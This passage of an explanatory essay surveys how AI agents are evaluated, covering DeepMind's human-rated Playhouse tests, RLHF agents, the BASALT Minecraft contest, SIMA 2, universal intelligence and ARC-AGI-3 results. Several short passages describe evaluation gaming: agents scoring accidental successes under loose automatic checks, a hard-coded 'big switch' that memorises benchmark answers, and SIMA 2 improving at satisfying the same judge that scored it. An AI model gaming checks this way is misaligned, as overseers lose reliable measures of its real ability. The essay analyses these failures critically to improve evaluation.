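In live episodes, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time. The other agents' live scores were also close to their observed ones. The researchers suggested that a live setter may help slightly by keeping out of the solver's way.

This is limited evidence that live contact adds little, because the comparison was narrow. The researchers left two prompts out of the observational evaluation, one asking the solver to hand something over and one asking for two things in a row, because a replayed setter can't react to what the solver does. Interaction should matter most for prompts like these. Raters also judged the live episodes afterwards from recordings, so the experiment compared live requests with replayed ones and didn't test whether people judge differently when they take part.

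Log probability was a poor guide to raters' preferences. Raters preferred the two agents that had practised with the reward for seeming human, but those agents predicted human actions worse than the agents trained only by imitation. A later DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, explains how this can happen. Players spend most of their time doing very little, and log probability gives a moment of standing still as much weight as the moment of grabbing a toy, so an agent can score well by predicting hundreds of pauses and still pick up the wrong toy.

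The raters were fairly consistent. About 88% of individual labels matched the majority for human solvers, and about 92% did for human setters. People usually succeeded, which made high agreement easier to reach. Additional human ratings reached about 90% on balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, across recordings of people and agents.

The researchers also trained a model to replace the raters for requests to carry out an action. It used the video and the request to predict whether people would call the episode a success. The model was trained only on recordings of people, and its balanced accuracy was 82% on new recordings of people but 62% on the best agent's recordings. Yet its predicted success rates for a range of agents closely followed the rates from human raters, accounting for about 92% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.92$).

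A judge can be poor at scoring single episodes and still be good at comparing agents. Suppose it passes 70% of real successes and 45% of real failures, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. If an agent really succeeds 60% of the time, the judge will pass 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60% of its episodes. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the figure is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, but it is easy to detect over thousands of episodes. The comparison is reliable only if the judge makes the same mistakes with both agents. If the weaker agent's failures look more convincing and the judge passes 60% of them, it will pass 62% of that agent's episodes and rank it above the stronger one.

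In the Playroom, a machine well below human level could already do part of the judges' job. This is consistent with the oracle argument, which concerns a judge that is right about every interaction, but it shows that researchers may not need such a judge.

### The Standardised Test Suite

By 2022 DeepMind's team had moved to the Playhouse, a simulated house with several rooms, and was building better agents faster than people could test them. Live sessions lasted five minutes and contained about 3.5 requests on average. Each agent went through about 2,200 sessions, or more than 180 hours of play.

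The team's answer was the Standardised Test Suite, which keeps the human verdict but removes the live interaction:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people playing, which they have kept out of the agents' training. The first version had ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting an object or answering a yes/no question.
2. The computer replays the start of a recording. The agent sees what the human solver saw, and its character does exactly what the human solver did.
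3. At a chosen takeover point, for example just after the request, the agent starts to act for itself and continues for a fixed time.
4. The computer records this continuation. With ten attempts at each scenario, an agent produces 1,600 recordings.
5. Human raters watch the recordings and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the share of recordings in which it succeeds.

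In one scenario, the setter asked the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it, so it had apparently understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the whole request. Raters can see this at once in a video, but not from a score alone.

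The researchers then checked how closely each measure's ranking of their agents matched the ranking from live interaction:

| Measure | Source of the verdict | Rank correlation with live interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | People watching recordings | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks | Hand-written rules | 0.64 |
| Log probability | Match with recorded human actions | 0.46 |

The suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live interaction needed. The team could evaluate five and a half times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters, and eventually tested more than 500. The team could also test agents too large to run in real time, as live interaction requires.

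These results count against the half of the view that says live interaction is necessary, since removing it reduced accuracy much less than removing the human verdict did. The correlation of 0.81 still leaves plenty of disagreement, but some of it may come from the live sessions, because people tend to give weaker agents easier instructions. Suppose a weak agent manages 80% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, while a strong agent manages 95% and 60%. With an equal mix, they score 50% and 77.5%. But if people notice that the weak agent is struggling and make four fifths of its requests easy, its score rises to 68% and most of the gap disappears. The suite gives every agent the same requests, so when its scores disagree with those from live interaction, the live scores may be wrong, even though they are treated as the gold standard.

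However, the suite is seriously limited because nobody controls the setter's character after the takeover point. The character stands still, so the suite can't test a conversation with several turns or handing over an object. The researchers could split a conversation into separate turns, but they doubted that this would be realistic, because in a real conversation an agent that makes a mistake in its first reply has to deal with the consequences in its second. The method also needs a world that a computer can reset exactly, which rules out most robots. The suite covers only the scenarios chosen for it, so it becomes less informative as agents master the easier ones.

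Human players scored only about 73% on the suite, although experts could get close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them, and in 25 of those the player hadn't tried at all. In the other 41, the problem was the rating. Raters had marked a success as a failure by mistake, had been too strict about things like a potted plant lying on its side, or had to judge an ambiguous answer, such as the name of a colour between pink and white.

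### Why the cheap measures stopped agreeing

The 2020 paper reported that its measures, from scripted tasks to live interaction, "generally agree" about which agents are better. Two years later, much the same team found that scripted tasks and log probability were poor substitutes for live interaction. The agents had changed more than the measures had. In 2020 they ranged from versions without vision or language, which carried out fewer than 5% of requests, to one that carried out 57%. An imprecise measure can rank agents that far apart, but it can't reliably rank agents of similar ability. The 2022 paper reported that its substitute measures could identify a particularly bad agent but became too noisy to trust above a certain level of competence.

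The 2020 summary also slightly overstated the agreement with human verdicts. Log probability already ranked the agents in the wrong order at that time, so only the scripted-task results matched those verdicts.

Scripted tasks cover a small part of what people ask for. An agent that can't lift anything will fail at both the scripted tasks and people's own requests. But once agents can do the basic things, they probably differ in how they handle unusual requests, which the scripts don't contain. If so, a fixed set of simple tests will tend to become less informative as agents improve, even if nobody tries to cheat.

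### Agents that learn from their judges

DeepMind next used human verdicts for training as well as testing. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters watched recorded sessions and marked the moments of progress and error described earlier. They made about 5.1 million marks across 364,690 episodes. A reward model learned from these marks to estimate how well a session was going, and at each step the agent received a reward equal to the change in that estimate. For example, the reward was positive when the agent picked up the right fruit and negative when it picked up the wrong one.

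When people played with the resulting agent live and judged it, it succeeded 89% of the time, a little over nine tenths of the human rate, and did clearly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. The researchers also trained an agent on the automatic checks from the six scripted tasks. This agent did well on those tasks but poorly when raters judged it on requests people had made up. This result is stronger evidence against scripted tests than a weak correlation, because it shows what an agent learns when a script replaces human judgement.

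The team then tried repeating the process on one kind of request, building a tower. People asked the imitation agent for towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the recordings, and the researchers trained a reward model and a new agent. They collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, updated the reward model and trained again. DeepMind reported these success rates:

| Tower builder | Success rate |
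|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 0.28 |
| Agent after the first round | 0.57 |
| People | 0.61 |
| Agent after the second round | 0.72 |

The final agent did better than people at a task it had learned from people's judgements. An agent that only imitates people will copy their clumsiness and lapses of attention along with their skill. Judgements let an agent keep the good moves and drop the bad ones, and a rater can recognise a steady tower without being able to stack one quickly with a mouse and keyboard. Judging took less skill here than doing the task, which bears on step 2 of the oracle argument.

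This doesn't show that the agent had become too capable for people to judge. Human raters determined the success rates by watching recorded continuations, and they could easily tell whether a tower was standing. The figure for people is also a modest standard to beat, because it is an average over players, some of whom may have been hurrying or not trying. The researchers also didn't report how the tower builders did in live sessions.

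People also had to stay involved throughout. The researchers noted that a reward model built this way is reliable only for behaviour close to the current agent's, so they needed new human marks as the agent changed. The marks also favour immediately visible progress. If the best way to mend a leaning tower is to take it apart, a rater may mark the first removed block as an error, and the agent may learn never to remove one. A later section covers the danger of training too hard against a reward model.

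### Waterfalls in Minecraft

All of this evidence comes from one company's simulated rooms. The BASALT competitions, which researchers from several universities and companies ran in 2021 and 2022, are a useful comparison because they faced the same problem with different tasks and judges. The name stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks", and the setting was Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build with blocks. As Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe them, the 2022 tasks were:

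- **Find a cave.** The agent has three minutes to find one and must end the game when it is inside. It may not dig its own.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent builds a "beautiful waterfall" in the mountains and then moves to a good spot for a scenic picture of it.
- **Build an animal pen.** The pen stands beside a village house, has a gate, and holds at least two animals of one kind. The agent must not harm the village.
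- **Build a village house.** The house suits the style of the village without copying another house exactly, and stands in an appropriate place. The agent then gives a short tour.

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function, a program that scores each attempt. A program could easily check parts of the tasks, such as the number of animals in a pen, but nobody had a formula for judging whether a waterfall was beautiful or a house was in an appropriate place.

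Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and said which had done better or called it a draw. The second-placed team reports in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) that the judges also compared how human-like the agents seemed.

A system called TrueSkill turned the comparisons into ratings. It estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every comparison. Beating a highly rated agent raises the skill estimate more than beating a low-rated one. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset from the competition, lists the ability to compare many algorithms as an advantage of TrueSkill over Elo, the rating system best known from chess.

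To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each agent's rating $x$ on a task into

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating on that task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. The 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the contest. If all the agents were almost equally bad at building houses and $\sigma$ was 0.1, dividing by 0.1 would turn a meaningless lead of 0.1 into a whole point.

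In 2022 the organisers collected 3,049 usable judgements from 65 online workers, after discarding 417 poor ones. The workers had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and explain each choice, which helped the organisers to find people who weren't paying attention. The organisers also entered two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

| Entrant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
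| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation agent | -0.32 |
| Random actions | -1.35 |

So the judges easily told people from agents, and agents from random behaviour, but they found close comparisons harder. They called a draw in 28% of comparisons for caves and about 44% for pens and houses. The draw rate had been 80% the year before. Better agents may explain the drop, but Milani and colleagues pointed out that the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to online workers.

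The first competition showed that such rankings can be fragile. Its top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, far ahead of the fourth at 0.05. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) thought it plausible that a second round of judging would have changed the order of the top three, even though the first had used thousands of comparisons. A public leaderboard based on fewer comparisons had produced a completely different ranking from the final one. The scores are also relative to the other entrants, so they do not show whether the 2022 winner was better than the 2021 winner.

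Human judging also had the unexpected advantage that the organisers could allow almost any method, because a better waterfall was progress however the agent made it. GoUp used learned programs to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and hand-written sequences of actions to put up walls and doors. So people could write much of the code for building a house even though they couldn't write the code for judging one, the reverse of what happened with the towers.

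One of the 2021 teams tried to train an agent without human judges, using a reward model built from automatic labels. The labels ranked human clips above an agent's clips, an agent's clips above random play, and later moments above earlier ones. Shah and colleagues report that the model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training with it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the examples were easy to tell apart without revealing much about the task. For instance, a model could distinguish people from agents by how smoothly they move, without learning anything about how to make a waterfall.

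BASALT supports the claim that some tasks need a capable judge, but not that the judge has to interact with the agent. Its judges never gave an agent an instruction or answered its questions. That was reasonable for tasks whose instructions were fixed in advance, but a test without such interaction would reveal little about an agent that is supposed to work with someone.

### Embodied agents since 2025

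Researchers call agents like these "embodied" because they act through a body, real or simulated. The successors to the agents from 2020 to 2022 use large general-purpose models. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent based on the company's Gemini model. The agent plays commercial video games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, holds conversations, and can work out that a "house colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one.

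The team chose its evaluation method based on what was possible in each world. In research environments, including the old Playhouse, a program checked the positions of objects directly. Commercial games don't usually reveal that information, so programs read the on-screen text or checked pixel colours. Where nobody could easily write a check, human raters watched videos, and each video received five independent ratings.

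The automatic checks had also improved. Under the one-metre rule described earlier, an agent could succeed just by carrying an object past its target. The SIMA Team guarded against similar accidental successes by requiring the text that signals success to stay on the screen for several seconds. In some tasks an agent also failed if it did too much after finishing, which tests whether it can detect that it has finished. Other tasks gave the agent a series of instructions, each arriving when it had completed the last, to make the test more like a live session.

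SIMA 2 roughly doubled the previous version's success rate and came close to human players on both the human and the automatic evaluations. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the programs could replace the raters, because the two methods covered different tasks. The team also warned against reading too much into the comparison with people, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people more often ran out of time, whereas agents failed because they explored badly.

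Live interaction played a smaller part, mainly in exploring what the agent could do in unfamiliar worlds. For example, the researchers guided it by hand through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a story-based game that it had never seen in training. In 2026, *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* used live interaction again, but with an AI judge instead of a human.

SIMA 2 also learned from a machine judge. In ASKA, a Viking survival game not included in the agent's earlier training, Gemini watched its attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, and they counted a score of 50 or more as a success. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated training on its own attempts, it succeeded on every task, and its average score passed that of experienced human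 players.

The same Gemini-based judge supplied the training signal and that final score, so the result shows that the agent got better at satisfying the judge. A separate run, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, provided better evidence. The researchers gave the resulting agent instructions themselves and followed its progress through the game, where each new tool or building depends on earlier ones. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

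## The view that explicit tests should replace the human judge

Some researchers think intelligence should be measured by tests that are defined in advance and give the same result whoever runs them. A video game, for example, keeps a record of what is standing, so checking whether an agent has built a shelter doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2014) draws the usual comparison with aeronautics. Engineers can define flying by quantities such as speed, altitude and load, so they don't need a panel to decide whether a new aeroplane is flying.

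The imitation game does badly by this standard. Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, called it informal, imprecise and poorly suited to replication. They also objected that it lacks a series of smaller challenges along the way. A team whose program fools nobody can't tell whether it is any closer than it was last year. Results also depend on the judge. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recall a contest in which a person failed the test because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A judge who taught English literature might have decided differently.

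### Testing tasks or testing abilities

In *AI Evaluation* (2014), Hernández-Orallo divides tests of a machine's behaviour into three kinds:

- **Human discrimination:** people judge the machine, or researchers compare it with people. The imitation game and the Playroom ratings both belong here.
- **Problem benchmarks:** the machine works through a collection of problems, and a fixed rule scores its answers.
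- **Peer confrontation:** machines play against each other, as in computer chess, and a system such as Elo turns the results into ratings.

Real tests can combine these methods, as the Minecraft competition did when it turned human verdicts on single matches into ratings. Peer confrontation needs no judges if the game has clear rules, but a good result may only mean that the opponents were weak. Organisers can keep old entrants in the contest to compare one year with the next, but then newcomers can specialise in beating those old entrants.

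Benchmarks avoid that problem, but a system can score well on one without being able to solve new problems. Suppose a benchmark consists of 50 published puzzles. A team could solve each puzzle by hand and write a program that recognises which one it has received and prints the stored answer. Hernández-Orallo calls this the "big switch". The program would score 100% but fail on a fifty-first puzzle. Most teams are more honest than this, but they still study the problems and build what they learn into their systems, so he complains that such benchmarks partly "evaluate the researchers, not their systems". He recommends generating a very large number of problems, or keeping them secret until the test.

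He also thinks most benchmarks test the wrong kind of thing. A bank that buys a program to read cheques only needs to know how well it reads cheques. But people will ask a general assistant for things its designers never considered, and for that it needs abilities, such as learning and reasoning, that carry over from one task to another. An ability isn't directly visible, so a tester has to infer it from performance on many tasks. Psychologists do this with item response theory, which in one common form gives the probability of a correct answer as

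$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $a$ controls how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With $a = 1.5$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, a test-taker of ability 2 succeeds 26% of the time and one of ability 4 succeeds 84% of the time. The question separates those two well, but it is little use for comparing abilities 7 and 9, since both will almost always get it right. An adaptive test therefore chooses each question based on the answers so far. Hernández-Orallo found no AI benchmark in 2014 that did this.

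The difficulty $b$ usually comes from how a population of test-takers performed, which works for schoolchildren but less well for machines. For example, a pocket calculator can easily multiply two ten-digit numbers, which nearly everyone finds hard. An alternative is to derive difficulty from the structure of the problem alone. Legg and Hutter based a definition of intelligence on a similar idea.

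### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, for them, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and gets a dollar if it was right. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's universal intelligence is then

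$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
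- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular idealised computer, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

To see how the sum works, imagine that only three environments exist, and compare a simple learning program with a chess program that can do nothing else. The numbers are invented:

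| Environment | Complexity $K$ | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "left" to earn reward | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Do something different each turn | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128. The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, although it is perfect at by far the hardest of the three. Legg and Hutter also give a low score to the chess computer Deep Blue, because it would miss the simplest pattern in any environment except chess.

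The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. On an intelligence test, 58 is wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

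Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and, more fundamentally, because $K$ can't be calculated in general. You might find a 500-bit program that describes an environment, but to prove that it is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter program. You could run them all, but some would still be running a year later, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually produce the right description and which will run for ever.

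The choice of reference machine can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose somebody picks a machine with the rules of chess built in, so that the chess environment takes 2 bits to describe, while the other two take 6 and 8. The chess program now scores 1/4, or 0.25, and the learner scores 0.9/64 + 0.5/256, or about 0.016, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem, but expected the effect to be small for very capable agents if the machine is simple. They knew of no elegant way to single out the right machine, so someone has to decide that one with chess built in is an unreasonable choice.

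Practical versions replace $K$ with something a computer can calculate. In Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which people have taken, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The difficulty of each question is rated using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. The test covers only pattern-spotting, since the test-taker never acts on anything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the full definition into a working test for agents that act.

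Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the properties a good measure should have, meaning that it must not rely on the opinions of human judges. Yet they defended their own formula partly on the grounds that it ranks simple agents in the order "we would intuitively expect", with random behaviour at the bottom and agents that remember and plan further up. They also admitted that they didn't know how well a human would do, and that some learning algorithms might do about as well. If the formula ranked a small program above every living mathematician, most researchers would probably conclude that the formula was flawed.

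That isn't necessarily a problem for them, since the thermometer had to agree roughly with touch before anyone trusted it over touch. But the thermometer also helped explain much else, such as when water boils and how gases expand, and universal intelligence hasn't yet helped explain nearly as much.

### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published another definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that the Turing test leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable human judges, who have no clear definition or procedure of their own. He was almost as critical of ordinary benchmarks, because a developer with enough training data, or enough patience to write rules by hand, can reach nearly any level of skill at a fixed task. A high score may therefore reflect the developer's data and effort more than the machine's intelligence.

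Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights in his full formula, it is an average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has practised on. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it has seen since. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure, unless its developers programmed the strategy into it.

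It is hard to measure everything a system knew beforehand, so Chollet designed his tests to give all test-takers the same start by requiring only "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists think people have from very early in life. It includes a basic sense of shape and of inside and outside, and the ideas that objects persist and can collide and that some things pursue goals. A test that required English or knowledge of traffic lights would be unfair to a clever system that had never encountered them.

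Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would suit any possible being. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition uses human ability as the standard without relying on people to judge whether a system meets it.

The first test Chollet built on these ideas, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2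 rose from 24% to over 91% in a year.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which it keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The Foundation told the AI models only that they were playing a game and should try to win it, so they had to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Hernández-Orallo had already proposed in 2014 that an existing contest for general game-playing programs should stop telling the programs the rules.

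The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each game starts with an easy level that works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that each game was new. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. Luck plays little part, because the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

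The score for a level compares the AI's number of actions $a$ with a human baseline $h$. *VISTA* (2026) gives the rule in the official scoring program as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI that finishes in 2 actions scores only 115%, which limits how much one lucky discovery can offset failures elsewhere. An unfinished level scores zero.

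Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, and the total score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores only 25%, though many people would find it more impressive.

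The human figures come from 486 members of the public, whom the Foundation paid to play candidate games in a test centre in San Francisco. The Foundation describes the final games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each game on their first try. It doesn't mean that a typical person can finish all of them. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among only the people who completed it, so an AI that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player, which is a harder standard than matching the typical player.

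### From under 1% to 100%

When the Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. About two months later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record of about 1.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a single model almost finished the test in September. That model's successor reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

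| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Around June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

The two setups differ in what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for it. This affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best result in the standard one.

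*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the software that connects the model to the test. But the model chose every move, and the software gave it memory, not hints about the games. The people who set the baseline also remembered their earlier moves, so letting the model do the same seems at least as fair as testing it without memory. However, a model that forgets its own reasoning unless somebody builds software around it has a real limitation, which the standard setup reveals. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups, and readers have to decide which is relevant to their question.

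In one run with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people.

### Where human judgement comes back

No judge marked these games, so ARC-AGI-3 does meet the demand for a measure that anyone can repeat. But people made many decisions before the first game began, including what to count. The Foundation itself calls it an "opinionated decision" to reduce every kind of efficiency to the number of actions. An AI loses no points however long it thinks between moves. A test that counted money would still put people far ahead, because GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

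The designers also had to decide which games to include. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". If too few people could finish a game, the designers watched replays to see where players got stuck, and revised it. A program counted the players' moves, so the players made no judgements themselves, but somebody had judged that a fair test of general intelligence should contain only things people can do. A different designer might have included problems that no human can solve.

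Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. The Foundation wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, not perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception governs performance on the test. If so, the scores under 1% were weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seemed. The Foundation had tried to rule this out. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, so it could evidently read the grid. But the software also let the model run code on its record of the game, and that code may have processed some of the visual information for it. On another game the same software left the score at 0%, which illustrates Hernández-Orallo's complaint that a benchmark can measure the people who prepared for it.

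OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agreed that it had passed human efficiency and called this a major milestone, but declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, also found the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks. Both concluded that something was still missing by comparing what the test covers with what they mean by general intelligence, rather than from any score.

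This is to some extent "we'll know it when we see it" again, but ARC Prize had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has changed only its test, not its definition of AGI. Legg and Hutter defend changing a test while keeping the definition with the example of randomness. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random sequence, but no finite set of checks can fully capture it. When someone finds a patterned sequence that passes all the usual checks, mathematicians add a new check and keep the definition. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the definition of randomness is precise enough to prove that a given sequence fails it. ARC Prize's standard of acquiring "any skill a human can" is much vaguer, and people will disagree about whether a machine has met it.

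Supporters of explicit tests have a better reply. They can say that a judgement made once and written down is different from a fresh verdict on every output. The squared penalty in ARC-AGI-3 may be a questionable choice, but it is public. Critics can object to it, recalculate the scores without it, and check that it was applied equally to every company's model. The Foundation also chose it before knowing which model would benefit. None of this is true of a judge who watches two agents and prefers the second. The judge may also be tired or swayed by politeness, and nobody can rerun the judgement without those influences.

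The reply is a good one wherever a rule can settle whether an attempt succeeded, as when a computer checks a proof or a game detects a win. It is less useful for the ball and the box, where people could write down their judgement only by leaving out most of it, or for software that passes its tests but still isn't good enough for its maintainers. Written rules can also change. In March the Foundation said its official leaderboard would use no special harness, and by September it was reporting the adapted setup next to the standard one. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that any fixed set of tests would be enough. They call the search for a standard battery "futile" because a general system keeps learning and its users want it for countless purposes, and they ask for a theory of how to construct the right test for each purpose.

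### AGI in a contract

Some of Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so both companies had a practical reason to care how that would be decided. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that they had agreed OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit.

A profit figure has much of what supporters of explicit tests ask for, since the companies set it in advance and accountants can check earnings without any theory of intelligence. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a large sales force could get a mediocre system to the target, while a brilliant system would fail if its owner gave it away. And if a system only has to be "capable" of the profit, somebody still has to estimate what it could earn.

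Under the agreement that the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would instead have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Billions of dollars were at stake, which gave both companies good reason to want a clear rule, but they left the decision to human judges.

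## The view that a trained model can stand in for the human judge

A panel of experts can decide a single question worth billions of dollars, but it can't judge every answer a new chatbot gives. Supporters of the fourth view would have another model judge those answers. They agree that nobody can write a complete rule for good behaviour, but they think we don't need one. In their view, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, has learned from enough human writing to apply words like "helpful" and "clear" roughly as people do. Researchers call a model that grades the outputs of other systems an LLM judge.

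### How an LLM judge works

The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the output and some instructions, and returns a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Some judges scored one output against a rubric, a written list of what each mark means. Others chose the better of two outputs, checked facts against a reference text, or attached a label such as "unsafe".

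Suppose a hospital wants a model to grade summaries of patients' notes. The rubric might define a scale from 1 to 5 for completeness, with a 5 for a summary that mentions every current medicine and a 1 for one with a dangerous omission. The prompt can also include a few summaries that people have already marked. The simplest score is the number the model writes, but researchers can also average the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the probabilities are 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2.

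To validate the judge, researchers usually have people mark a sample of the same outputs and measure how well the two sets of marks match. Raw agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy when nearly everything passes, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

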